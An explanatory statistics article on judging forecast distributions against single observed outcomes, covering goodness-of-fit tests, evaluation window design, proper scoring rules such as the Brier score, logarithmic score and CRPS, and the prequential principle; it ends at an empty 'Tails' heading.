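# Evaluating a forecast distribution against realised observations when the true process is unknown

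## What is compared with what when a forecast distribution is evaluated?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for a quantity before it is observed. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) gives as examples the United Nations' population forecasts, the Bank of England's inflation projections and the probabilistic methods now widespread in meteorology. Forecast evaluation is the statistical assessment of how good such forecasts were and which of several forecasters did better. Evaluating a single-number forecast starts with subtracting it from the observed value, but this is not possible with a forecast distribution, because the forecast is a curve and the observation is a number.

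Suppose that on Monday evening a forecaster states a normal distribution with mean 18 °C and standard deviation 2 °C for the temperature at noon on Tuesday. This is the *forecast distribution*, F. It gives a reading between 16 and 20 °C a probability of about two thirds. At noon the thermometer shows 21 °C, which is the *outcome*, y (or Y, while it is still unknown). The *information set* is everything the forecaster could use on Monday evening, such as the readings up to that hour and the station's past records. The *true distribution*, P, is the distribution of Tuesday's noon temperature given a stated information set. P cannot be measured, and the thermometer reading is one value drawn from it.

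Whether a forecast distribution is correct depends on the stated information set. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates this with a simulation. In each period, a number μ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome then comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In weather terms, μ describes the latest observable state of the atmosphere. For a forecaster who sees μ, the correct distribution is normal with mean μ and variance 1. For one who does not, it is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, because the uncertainty about μ adds to the rest. Both distributions are correct given the information behind them, but the first is narrower and usually more helpful. The paper reserves the word "true" for the distribution based on the fullest information, which is known in a simulation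 but "remains hypothetical" for real weather.

### A stated distribution against a sample

Comparing a distribution with data is an old task in statistics. Its textbook form is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which Massey (1951), in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit*, set out with a table for practical use. The analyst writes down a distribution F in full and then takes N values, drawn independently from one unknown distribution P. For every threshold x, let k(x) be the number of sample values at or below x. The share k(x)/N climbs in steps from 0 to 1 as x increases, and if F is right it should stay close to the curve F(x). The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two:

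d = max |F(x) − k(x)/N|

If F is continuous and correct, the largest gap, d, has the same probability distribution whatever F is, so one table covers every case. With ten values, a gap above 0.410 occurs by chance in 5% of samples. When the number of values, N, is more than 35, the 5% threshold is 1.36/√N. Massey's worked example compares 511 values from a sampling experiment with a normal distribution given by theory. The largest gap is 0.024 and the threshold is 0.060, so the test gives no reason to doubt the normal distribution.

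Statisticians call this a *one-sample problem*: one distribution is stated, and the analyst knows the other only through data. In a *two-sample problem*, the analyst knows both only through data, as when someone uses temperature records from two stations to test whether the two places share a distribution. The comparison is then between two step functions, both affected by chance. According to a University of Minnesota course page, the random part of the gap scales with √(1/n) when one distribution is stated and with √(1/m + 1/n) when both sides are samples of sizes m and n. With 100 values from each station, the 5% threshold is therefore about 0.19, against 0.136 for 100 values and a stated distribution. A forecaster who states F spares the evaluator that extra noise, though some of it returns if the forecast consists only of simulated values.

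The one-sample test requires a completely specified distribution, which for Massey means "normal with a specified mean and a specified standard deviation", not just "normal". If an analyst fits the mean and standard deviation to a sample and then tests the fitted curve on the same sample, the fit will look better than it is. Massey tried this with 100 samples of ten values from a known normal distribution, fitting a curve to each by eye. Only 5% of the gaps exceeded 0.29, whereas the table's 5% threshold is 0.41. This error can reverse a conclusion. In an example on the Minnesota page, the uncorrected test gives a p-value of 0.158, while a simulation that allows for the fitting gives 0.004. The same page calls the one-sample test "fairly useless" in applied work because analysts rarely know every parameter in advance.

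That complaint doesn't apply to forecasting. Forecasters estimate parameters from data that precede the outcome, so the outcome is compared with a distribution whose parameters are already fixed.

### One outcome for each forecast

A forecaster has no sample of repeated outcomes from the same true distribution. Suppose a cold front is approaching on Tuesday evening, and the forecaster states a normal distribution with mean 11 °C and standard deviation 3 °C for Wednesday's temperature. Because the weather has changed, Wednesday's true distribution also differs from Tuesday's. Over a season this gives a sequence of forecast distributions F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on, a matching sequence of unobserved true distributions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and one outcome from each true distribution.

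A single outcome provides very little evidence about whether a forecast distribution is correct. Massey's table has a row for N = 1, where the 5% threshold is 0.975. With one value, the step function jumps from 0 to 1 at y, so d is the larger of F(y) and 1 − F(y), and the test rejects F only if the outcome lands in the outer 2.5% on either side. For Tuesday's forecast, that means below about 14.1 °C or above about 21.9 °C, so the reading of 21 °C passes. If the true distribution had the same spread but a mean of 20 °C, two degrees above the forecast mean, the test would detect the error from a single reading with a probability of only about 17%. About thirteen independent readings from the same distribution would give a better than even chance of detecting it, but only one reading is available for noon on that Tuesday. Lecture slides from CUSO, a network of universities in western Switzerland,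 likewise say that one pair of forecast and observation is not enough to assess *calibration*, the statistical agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes.

Pooling the outcomes does not restore the classical case. A year of noon temperatures is a mixture of 365 different distributions, so it can fairly test only a forecast for the year as a whole. A forecaster who ignored the weather charts and issued the year-round distribution every evening would match the pooled data very well, but would be of little use to anyone who needed to know the next day's temperature. The pooled comparison is right in some fields. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, give the example of climate modelling, where the evaluator compares one predictive distribution with the empirical distribution of many observations. Their formal treatment assumes that those observations are independent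 and share a distribution, which is not true in daily forecasting.

When the forecast distribution changes from one occasion to the next, evaluators pair each forecast with its own outcome and score each pair before averaging. A *scoring rule* S(F, y) assigns a penalty to the forecast F when y occurs, much as squared error does for a single-number forecast. Evaluators then compare forecasters by their average penalties over the same outcomes, normally with a *proper* rule, under which no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution.

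From here on, lower scores are better. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, use the same convention and warn that part of the literature reverses the sign. The labels "positively oriented" and "negatively oriented" don't reliably show which convention is in use, since Ziel and Berk call small-is-better scores "positively" oriented in one place and "negatively" oriented in others.

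### The layout of an evaluation

A single pair of forecast and outcome provides little evidence, so an evaluation needs many pairs. The forecasts must be made *out of sample*, meaning without using the outcomes they will be evaluated against. Ziel and Berk add that, in theory, it does not matter how the forecasts were produced, as long as they used only information available at the time. Archives of forecasts issued in real time are scarce, and most evaluations rely on what Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe as pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts, in which the researcher uses historical data to simulate what a model could have forecast in real time.

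Four numbers determine the design. The *estimation window*, of length T, is the stretch of past data the model learns from at each step. The *horizon* H is the number of periods each forecast covers. The shift K is how far the estimation window and the forecast periods move forward between one forecast and the next, and N is the number of forecasts. The *evaluation window* is the run of periods that supplies the forecasts and their outcomes. The table below shows the first three steps, for shifts of one day and three days, of a temperature model that learns from 730 days and forecasts the next three.

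| Forecast | Learns from (K = 1) | Forecasts (K = 1) | Learns from (K = 3) | Forecasts (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | days 1–730 | days 731–733 | days 1–730 | days 731–733 |
| 2 | days 2–731 | days 732–734 | days 4–733 | days 734–736 |
| 3 | days 3–732 | days 733–735 | days 7–736 | days 737–739 |

When the horizon H is greater than one, the forecast is a joint distribution for H values, and the outcome is all H readings together. For example, three consecutive noon temperatures are one draw from a three-dimensional distribution rather than three draws from a common distribution. A longer horizon therefore still provides only one draw.

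Whenever K is smaller than H, the forecast periods overlap. With a shift of one day, day 733 belongs to the first three forecasts, so an unusual temperature on that day can worsen all three scores. An evaluation window of 300 days yields 298 forecasts with a shift of one and only 100 with a shift of three, but the 298 scores are far from independent. The Diebold-Mariano test, the standard test for a difference between two average scores, has to allow for this dependence. Ziel and Berk prefer periods that do not overlap, for statistical reasons, but concede that a different choice is often needed in practice. Their airline passenger example has a horizon of 12 and a shift of 3, so neighbouring forecasts share nine periods. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail sales, uses a shift of one to get as many evaluations as possible and covers a complete year so that fluctuations within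 the year do not distort the result.

Ziel and Berk write X₁ to X_N for the forecast variables, Y₁ to Y_N for the variables being forecast, and y₁ to y_N for the observed values of those variables. They want to compare the distributions of the X's with the observed y's, not with the distributions of the underlying Y's. From this they conclude that evaluation requires a "one sample testing framework for comparing distributions". All the observations also have to be in, so a forecast for the next three days can be evaluated only after the third day is over. Massey's one-sample setting has one stated distribution and N values, whereas theirs has N stated distributions with one value each. This gives N one-sample problems of the smallest possible size, which the scores combine.

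An average over such different cases is informative only if the cases have something in common. Ziel and Berk remark that it helps if both the forecasts and the underlying variables have properties like stationarity, ergodicity or finite variance within the evaluation window. *Stationarity* means that the joint distribution of a series does not change when it is shifted in time. *Ergodicity* means that the average over one long run of a stationary series converges to its expected value. Finite variance limits how much single extreme values can distort that average. But they add that the evaluator can influence only the forecasting model, not the underlying variables.

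The estimation window is one place where that influence matters. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (Casini, 2018) distinguishes three schemes. The fixed scheme estimates the model once, on the initial data. The recursive scheme re-estimates it at each step on all the data so far, so the window expands. The rolling scheme, which is the one in the table, also re-estimates at each step but keeps the window the same length, dropping the oldest data as new data arrive. Ziel and Berk recommend rolling windows and call expanding ones unsuitable for evaluation. They do not explain why, but their remark on stationarity suggests a reason. A rolling window applies the same calculation to the latest T observations each time, so if the series is stationary, the forecasts are too. An expanding window adds data at each step, so later forecasts are in effect based on more information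 than early ones.

Rolling and expanding windows are both in current use. *Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses a rolling window of fixed length for each stock market, between 3,921 and 4,102 trading days, and re-estimates six models every day from January 2020 to May 2026. It trains the neural networks from scratch each time, so no estimates carry over from one window to the next. *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) uses expanding windows for South African wind stations, with five starting points and ten test days after each. The training data grew from 80 days for the first ten forecasts to 1,447 days for the last ten, so an average over all fifty forecasts doesn't describe either the first or the last model very well.

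The effect of using an expanding window probably depends on how short the window is at the start. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) reports three tests on the same evaluation sample in a financial application, using an expanding window that began at 3,000 observations and rolling windows of 1,500 and 750. The p-values were 0.01, 0.00 and 0.00. The paper also cites Hassler and Pohle's systematic comparison for daily return volatility, in which forecasting performance hardly changed once the window exceeded a certain size. So Ziel and Berk's blanket rejection of expanding windows looks too strong for series with thousands of past observations, though it seems right for a model that starts with 80.

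## Why are outcomes used in place of the true distribution?

The most direct way to judge a forecast would be to compare it with the true distribution. If a forecaster states a 0.7 probability of rain and the true probability is 0.4, the forecast is 0.3 too high. But a rain gauge shows only whether it rained. In *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) identify this as the obstacle to measuring accuracy directly, since the evaluator would have to compare the forecasts with the "actual but unknown probabilities" of the events. Past records can't supply those probabilities either, because each occasion has only one outcome.

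### Putting the outcome in place of the probability

Suppose the true probability of rain is p and the forecast probability is q. The outcome Y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. An evaluator would like to know the squared error (q − p)², but p is unknown, so the evaluator computes (q − Y)² instead. The average of this over many occasions is the *Brier score*. Replacing p with Y is reasonable because the expected value of Y is p. The table shows three forecasts for a day on which the true probability of rain is 0.4.

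| Forecast q | Squared error (q − p)² | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

In every row, the expected penalty is 0.24 higher than the squared error. This difference is p(1 − p), the variance of the outcome. It is called the score's *entropy*, and the squared error is called its *divergence*. The entropy does not depend on the forecast, so it cancels when an evaluator compares two forecasters. The forecast of 0.5 beats the forecast of 0.7 by 0.08 in both columns, and with enough outcomes an evaluator can estimate such differences without knowing the true probabilities.

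Lai and colleagues did this with the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009. Forecasts made one day ahead had a Brier score of 0.125. Forecasts made two days ahead were less accurate, with a score 0.021 worse (95% confidence interval ±0.010). The 0.125 is harder to interpret because it could be almost entirely forecast error or almost entirely uncertainty that no forecaster could have removed.

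Some measures of error give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs when the outcome Y replaces the true probability p. Suppose the penalty is the absolute gap between q and Y, and a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 95%. Stating 0.95 gives an expected penalty of 0.095, while stating 1 gives 0.05, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Lai and colleagues point out that this incentive would disappear if the evaluator could compare q with p. Since that isn't feasible, the evaluator needs a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score.

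### A different truth for each information set

The correct forecast distribution depends on what the forecaster knows, so even an evaluator who could look up true distributions would have to decide whose to use. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, where the outcome is μ plus random noise, the correct forecast is the normal distribution N(μ, 1) for someone who sees μ and N(0, 2) for someone who does not. On a day when μ is 1.5, the first forecaster gives an outcome above 2 a probability of 31%, and the second gives it 8%. Both are correct because 31% of outcomes exceed 2 on days when μ is 1.5, and 8% do over all days.

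Using either distribution as the standard gives odd results. If the evaluator takes N(0, 2) as the truth, the forecaster who sees μ is wrong every day, despite being the better informed of the two. If the evaluator takes N(μ, 1), the other forecaster is marked down for lacking information, even though that forecaster made perfect use of what was available. There is also no obvious limit to how much information the standard should assume. If the noise is the sum of two independent parts, each with variance ½, then a third forecaster who sees μ and one of those parts should state a distribution with variance ½. A forecaster who saw everything would put all the probability on the value that then occurs. The outcome is the same for all of these forecasters, although each should state a different distribution.

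Tsyplakov (2013), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, calls a forecast *ideal* with respect to an information set if it equals the distribution of the outcome given that information. Under a proper scoring rule, no other forecast based on the same information has a better expected score. Tsyplakov also separates the forecaster from the examiner, who may know different things. An examiner who sees μ will find N(0, 2) badly calibrated, because on days when μ is 1.5 the outcome exceeds 2 about four times as often as the forecast implies. An examiner who does not see μ can work it out from the forecast N(μ, 1), so Tsyplakov adds the forecast to the examiner's own information before judging whether the forecast is calibrated.

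### The prequential principle

The statistician Philip Dawid held that an evaluator should look only at forecasts and outcomes, which is a stronger position than using outcomes because something better is unavailable. He set out this approach in a paper for the Royal Statistical Society's 150th anniversary (Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*) and called it *prequential*, from "predictive" and "sequential". The forecaster states a forecast for the next value, sees the value, states the next forecast, and so on. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid words the *prequential principle* as a requirement that the assessment should depend only on the forecasts the system delivered for the observed sequence, and not "on how it might have behaved for other sequences".

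Suppose two forecasting systems both give rain a probability of 0.5 on Monday. If Monday is wet, both will give 0.8 for Tuesday. If Monday is dry, system A will give 0.2 and system B 0.6. Monday turns out wet, so both systems have issued the same two forecasts, 0.5 and 0.8, and the principle requires the same assessment for both. It therefore excludes comparing Tuesday's outcome with the probability each system gave to a wet Tuesday before the week began. That probability is 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, and the difference comes entirely from the forecasts they would have issued after a dry Monday.

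Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, use such advance probabilities as one of two examples of criteria that violate the principle. The other is the ordinary significance level, the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the observed one. It generally depends on outcomes that did not occur and on the forecasts that would have gone with them. To keep some use of significance levels, they add a *strong* prequential principle, which allows such a statement if its dependence on the forecaster's full strategy vanishes, at least in long sequences. For example, the sum of the gaps between outcomes and stated probabilities q, divided by the square root of the summed q(1 − q), is approximately standard normal for correct forecasts, whatever strategy produced them.

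One argument for the principle is that there may be no strategy to inspect. Dawid and Vovk give the example of a weather forecaster who simply produces a probability each day. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) describes 2,820 rain forecasts of this kind that a forecaster in Chicago made between 1972 and 1976, each twelve hours ahead and stated in tenths. Grouping the days by stated probability and comparing that probability with the share of rainy days in each group shows that the forecasts were well calibrated, without requiring any view on how the forecaster reached them. The same procedure works for a physical or statistical model, and the evaluator does not have to list the information that went into the forecasts.

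Dawid's reason is more philosophical. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), he said he saw little point in estimating an unknown mean, since nobody will ever find out whether the estimate was correct, whereas a statement about something observable can turn out to be false.

There is also a mathematical argument for using outcomes. An evaluator can test a sequence of forecasts by betting against them at the stated odds, which requires only the forecasts and the outcomes, or by considering every strategy that might have produced the forecasts and checking whether the result was improbable under all of them. Vovk (2009), in a later paper also called *Prequential probability*, proved that for yes-or-no outcomes the two approaches assign the same probability to every event of practical interest. In these cases, an evaluator who has only the forecasts therefore does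 not need to assume a strategy behind them.

Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that his own prequential principle was "rather vague" and that few people had taken it up. He also said that the theory works well only for forecasts one step ahead. If a forecaster issues a forecast for the coming week every day, the results begin to depend on assumptions about the underlying process, which the approach was meant to avoid. He said of forecasting a week ahead, "I don't know what to do with it." This is a considerable gap, since many of the forecasts people rely on look more than one period ahead.

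Another objection is that a record can be too easy to fake. Derr and Williamson (2024), in *Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration*, review results in economics showing that if a test accepts any forecaster who states the true probabilities, a forecaster who does not know them can also pass by choosing forecasts partly at random. One remedy in that literature lets the tester ask what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently, which the prequential principle forbids. However, these results concern certifying a single forecaster and do not carry over directly to comparing two forecasters' scores on the same outcomes.

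Obeying the principle also does not prove that a method is good. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) presents a test that rejects a model when a rival's forecasts of the observed data are sufficiently better. The test obeys the principle, but the paper adds that this alone does not justify using the test. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) notes that a good calibration record does not guarantee that the forecasts come from a single coherent joint distribution. This matters to someone who needs the probability of a sequence of events, such as a week without rain.

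Probably the most practical objection is that someone choosing between systems A and B for next year would want to know what each does after a dry day, which a record of only wet Mondays does not show. A longer record will usually include dry days, so the problem is most serious for rare conditions. The principle is persuasive as a rule for scoring past forecasts, but less so for deciding which system to trust in conditions the record does not cover, where knowing how a system works is useful evidence.

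### When a direct comparison is possible

In a simulation study, the researcher chooses the true distribution and can measure each forecast's error against it. This is a good way to test an evaluation method, but it is of little use for judging a real forecaster, because the process that produces real outcomes is unknown.

With real data, a direct comparison becomes possible when several outcomes share one probability. Banks, for example, sort their borrowers into *risk buckets* and treat everyone in a bucket as equally likely to default. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires at least seven buckets for borrowers who have not yet defaulted. Lai and colleagues use this structure to estimate the term that separates the Brier score from the squared error, p(1 − p). If a bucket has n outcomes and the event occurred in a share m of them, the estimate is

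v = n · m(1 − m) / (n − 1)

Subtracting v from the Brier score leaves an estimate of (q − p)².

Suppose that ten days share the same probability of rain, that the forecast was 0.7 on each, and that it rained on four.

- The penalty is 0.09 on each of the four wet days and 0.49 on each of the six dry days, so the mean score is (0.36 + 2.94)/10 = 0.33.
- The share of wet days is 0.4, so v = 10 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 9 = 0.267.
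- The estimated squared error is 0.33 − 0.267 = 0.063, which corresponds to a forecast about 0.25 away from the true probability.

The share of wet days in a sample of ten differs from p by chance. Treating the observed share of 0.4 as the true probability gives a squared error of (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09, which includes this noise as apparent forecast error. The adjustment removes the extra 0.027.

The method fails when each bucket holds one outcome. The share m is then either 0 or 1, so m(1 − m) and n − 1 are both 0, which leaves v undefined. Leaving out the division doesn't help, because the estimated variance would then always be zero, as if every event had been certain in advance. Suppose the forecast is 0.7 and the day is wet, giving a penalty of 0.09. Rain may have been certain, making the forecast 0.3 too low, or the forecast may have been exactly right. One outcome isn't enough to tell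 which, and forecasters usually have only one outcome per forecast.

Two outcomes per bucket are enough in principle. The estimate v is then 0 if they agree and 0.5 if they differ, which averages out to p(1 − p) over many buckets, but it can be far off in any one bucket. For example, with a forecast of 0.5, one wet day and one dry day, the estimated squared error is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, even though a squared error can't be negative. Lai and colleagues need at least three outcomes per bucket to attach a standard error to the adjusted score.

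They checked the method in simulations of 300 events, where they knew the true probabilities. With buckets of 15, their standard error for the adjusted score was on average 18% too large, which makes the confidence intervals wider than necessary. For differences between two forecasters' Brier scores, which need no such subtraction, the average standard error was within 2% of the correct value in all three scenarios.

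The adjustment assumes that everything in a bucket has the same probability, and it can mislead when that is false. Suppose that rain was certain on four of the ten days above and impossible on the other six. The outcomes and forecasts are unchanged, so the adjusted score is still 0.063. But no day involved any uncertainty, so the true mean squared error is the unadjusted 0.33. Lai and colleagues show that unequal probabilities within a bucket tend to make the variance estimate too large. An overestimate makes a confidence interval too wide, which is a cautious error, but subtracting it from a score makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

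The probability of rain again depends on the information set. Someone who knows only that a day belongs to the bucket may well give all ten days the same chance of rain, while someone with a weather chart could give them different chances. The adjusted score estimates how far the forecast was from the first person's probability, but the forecast can be far from the second person's.

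## What does a proper scoring rule guarantee?

A proper scoring rule lets an evaluator estimate how much further one forecaster is from the true distribution than another, even with only one outcome per forecast. The evaluator still cannot measure how far either forecaster is from that distribution.

Suppose the outcome Y comes from the true distribution P, and write S(F, P) for the expected value of the penalty S(F, Y). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a scoring rule as *proper* if

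S(P, P) ≤ S(F, P)

for every true distribution P and every forecast F. The rule is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when F = P. The inequality alone is a weak requirement, since a rule that gave every forecast a penalty of 1 would satisfy it. Under a strictly proper rule, every forecast other than the true distribution has a higher expected penalty. The most widely used rules are all strictly proper:

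- The Brier score, for yes-or-no events, is (q − y)², with q the stated probability.
- The *logarithmic score* is −log f(y), where f is the density of the forecast distribution.
- The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, where F(x) is the forecast probability of a value at or below x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise.

The logarithmic score depends only on the forecast density at the value that occurred, and it is infinite if the forecast gave that value zero density. The CRPS uses the whole forecast distribution. It integrates the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at or below x" over all thresholds x, so it has the same units as the outcome, such as degrees.

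The absolute gap |y − q| is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. If the true probability is p, the expected gap is p + (1 − 2p)q, a straight line in q, so it always reaches its minimum at q = 0 or q = 1. When the true probability of rain is 0.4, the expected penalty is 0.48 for stating 0.4 and 0.40 for stating 0. Over many such days, a forecaster who always ruled out rain would score better than one who stated the exact probability, and more data would make this wrong ranking more certain.

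A similar problem arises with densities if the penalty is −f(y), which rewards a forecaster for the density placed on the outcome. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that such a score encourages forecasters to exaggerate the peaks of their own distributions. If the truth is a standard normal distribution, the correct forecast has an expected score of −0.282, while a normal forecast with half the correct standard deviation gets −0.357, which is better because lower is better. Doubling the reward and adding a penalty for concentration, ∫ f(x)² dx, corrects this. The result is the *quadratic score*, −2f(y) + ∫ f(x)² dx, which *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) lists among the strictly proper rules. The correct forecast then has an expected score of −0.282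 and the overconfident one −0.149.

### Why the unknown part cancels

The split of the expected Brier score into entropy and divergence has a counterpart for every proper scoring rule:

S(F, P) = H(P) + d(F, P)

Here H(P) = S(P, P) is the entropy, and d(F, P) = S(F, P) − S(P, P) is the divergence, the extra expected penalty for stating F instead of P. If the scoring rule is proper, the divergence is never negative.

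| Score | Entropy H(P) | Divergence d(F, P) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | p(1 − p) | (q − p)² |
| Logarithmic | −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx | ∫ p(x) log [p(x)/f(x)] dx |
| CRPS | ∫ P(x)(1 − P(x)) dx | ∫ (F(x) − P(x))² dx |

In the logarithmic row, p(x) is the density of P, and the divergence is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. The CRPS row follows from the Brier row. The true probability of an outcome at or below x is P(x) and the forecast probability is F(x), so the expected Brier score for this event is P(x)(1 − P(x)) + (F(x) − P(x))². Integrating each term over x gives the two entries in the CRPS row.

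For a rival forecast G of the same outcome, the entropy again cancels:

E[S(F, Y) − S(G, Y)] = d(F, P) − d(G, P)

Under a proper scoring rule, the observed difference between two forecasts' scores is an unbiased estimate of how much closer one forecast is than the other to the true distribution, measured on the scale of the chosen score.

The cancellation requires both forecasters to face the same cases. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores from different sets of situations reflect both forecasting performance and how predictable each set was. A forecaster working where the weather is steady can have a lower average score than a better forecaster elsewhere.

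For yes-or-no events, Lai and colleagues reach the same result by starting from the distance the evaluator wants to measure between the true probability p and the forecast q. They call a function a *linear equivalent* of that distance if it is linear in p and differs from the distance only by a term without q. For the squared error, (p − q)² = p² − 2pq + q², so −2pq + q² is a linear equivalent. Dropping p² does not affect a comparison, because p² is the same for every forecaster. Because the remaining expression is linear in p, the evaluator can replace p with the outcome Y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the expected value of −2Yq + q² is still −2pq + q². The Kullback-Leibler divergence also has a linear equivalent, −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is the expected logarithmic score.

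With one outcome per forecast, no scoring rule can estimate without bias the difference between two forecasts' absolute distances |p − q|. Any quantity calculated from a single yes-or-no outcome takes one value if the event occurs and another if it doesn't, so its expected value is a linear function of p. But the difference between the absolute distances of the forecasts 0.3 and 0.7 is flat up to p = 0.3, rises until p = 0.7 and is then flat again.

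Waghmare and Ziegel also give a conditional version of propriety, for true distributions that change from one occasion to the next. Let Y be the outcome and X the information available on each occasion, such as that day's weather chart. A rule is strictly proper exactly when, for every such X and Y, stating the distribution of Y given X is the only way to get the lowest expected score over all occasions (apart from occasions with probability zero). A forecaster therefore can't improve the expected score by sacrificing accuracy on some days to gain on others. Lai and colleagues prove a similar result for long records of yes-or-no events whose probabilities vary and may depend on the past. The difference between two forecasters' average scores converges to the difference between their average distances from the true probabilities, provided that the score differences do not become too variable.

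The identity also removes most of the difficulty over whose information defines the truth, because the difference between two forecasts' average divergences is the same for any information set that includes both forecasts. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the two correct forecasts, N(μ, 1) and N(0, 2), have expected logarithmic scores of 1.419 and 1.766, a difference of 0.347. If the evaluator takes the distribution given μ as the truth, the average divergences are 0 and 0.347. If the truth is also conditioned on half of the remaining noise, they are 0.347 and 0.693, with the same difference. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* cites a related theorem that if two forecasters both use their information perfectly, the one who knows more has the lower expected score under a strictly proper rule.

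### One correct forecast and one that is too wide

Suppose the true distribution is N(0, 1), the standard normal. One forecaster states N(0, 1), and a rival states N(0, 4), which has the right mean but twice the correct standard deviation. The logarithmic score is 0.919 + y²/2 for the correct forecast and 1.612 + y²/8 for the rival's. The expected value of y² is 1, so the expected scores are 1.419 and 1.737.

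For the CRPS, Waghmare and Ziegel give a second formula, E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. If the forecast is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average score over standard normal outcomes is √(2(1 + σ²)/π) − σ/√π. This is 0.564 when σ = 1 and 0.656 when σ = 2.

| Outcome | Log score, N(0, 1) | Log score, N(0, 4) | CRPS, N(0, 1) | CRPS, N(0, 4) |
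|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.919 | 1.612 | 0.234 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 1.419 | 1.737 | 0.602 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 2.919 | 2.112 | 1.453 | 1.205 |
| Expected value | 1.419 | 1.737 | 0.564 | 0.656 |

A proper scoring rule's guarantee applies to expected scores, not to the score for an individual outcome. The correct forecast has the lower expected value on both scores, but the wide forecast scores better when the outcome is 2. On the logarithmic score, the wide forecast scores better whenever |y| exceeds 1.36, which happens in about 17% of single cases. On the CRPS, it scores better in about 23%.

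A proper scoring rule also doesn't guarantee that the better forecast will score better over a short window. With independent outcomes, the wide forecast still has the better average logarithmic score about 10% of the time after five cases, about 5% after ten and about 1% after twenty. Those figures are for a very large error. If the wide forecast's standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 2, it would still be ahead after 100 cases nearly 25% of the time. Evaluators therefore average over as many cases as they can and test whether the difference in scores is larger than chance would produce.

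### Different scores, different rankings

A strictly proper score guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected score, but it does not guarantee a particular ranking of the other forecasts. For yes-or-no events, a graph of the entropy against the true probability p shows why. For the Brier score, the graph is the arch p(1 − p), and the expected score of a forecast q is the straight line that touches the arch at p = q. The line for q = 0.7 is 0.09 above the arch at p = 0.4, and this gap is the divergence.

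Any other strictly concave curve also lies below its tangents, so each one produces its own strictly proper score. Gneiting and Raftery prove the general version for distributions. The gap between a curve and its tangents depends on the curve's shape, so changing the score can reverse the ranking of two wrong forecasts.

Buchweitz and colleagues show this for forecasts with the wrong spread. Suppose again that the truth is N(0, 1), and that one forecaster doubles the variance while another halves it. The expected logarithmic scores are 1.516 for the doubled variance and 1.572 for the halved one, so the wide forecast scores better. The expected CRPS values are 0.584 and 0.578, so the narrow forecast scores better. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because these are expected values.

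The CRPS result does not require a normal distribution. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, and its divergence is unchanged when the forecast and true distributions are swapped. Stretching the true distribution by a factor σ therefore produces exactly σ times the divergence produced by shrinking it by the same factor. The logarithmic score usually penalises shrinking more, because a narrow forecast gives very low density to outcomes far from its centre, though Buchweitz and colleagues find families of distributions where this reverses.

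They found the same pattern in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of competing forecasts of the pandemic. The Hub's own ensemble ranked first on both the logarithmic score and the CRPS. But SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete ranked sixth on the logarithmic score and second on the CRPS, while OliverWyman-Navigator ranked fourth and eighth. Forecasters who gave relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high on the logarithmic score as on the CRPS.

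Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that all proper scores agree on the expected ranking of two forecasters if one has all the other's information, both use correct models, and neither model contains estimation error. Real forecasters rarely meet all three conditions, and if any of them fails, the ranking may depend on the score.

One of Patton's simulations resembles daily stock returns, with a longer tail on the side of losses. It compares a normal distribution, whose variance is estimated from the last 100 days, with the empirical distribution of those 100 days. The normal forecast has the wrong shape, and the empirical one has more estimation error. Over 10,000 simulated days, the normal forecast had the better average score on a proper version of the CRPS that weighted both tails equally, but the empirical distribution had the better average on another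 proper version that emphasised losses.

Patton recommends announcing in advance the single score that will be used to compare forecasts, so that forecasters can also fit their models to it. This seems right when the forecasts have one clear use, since the score can then reflect how much different errors matter for that use. But a public forecast has many users, and no single score suits them all. Reporting two or three scores separately is then more informative, but averaging them could hide a clear advantage on the score that matters to a particular user.

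### Tails

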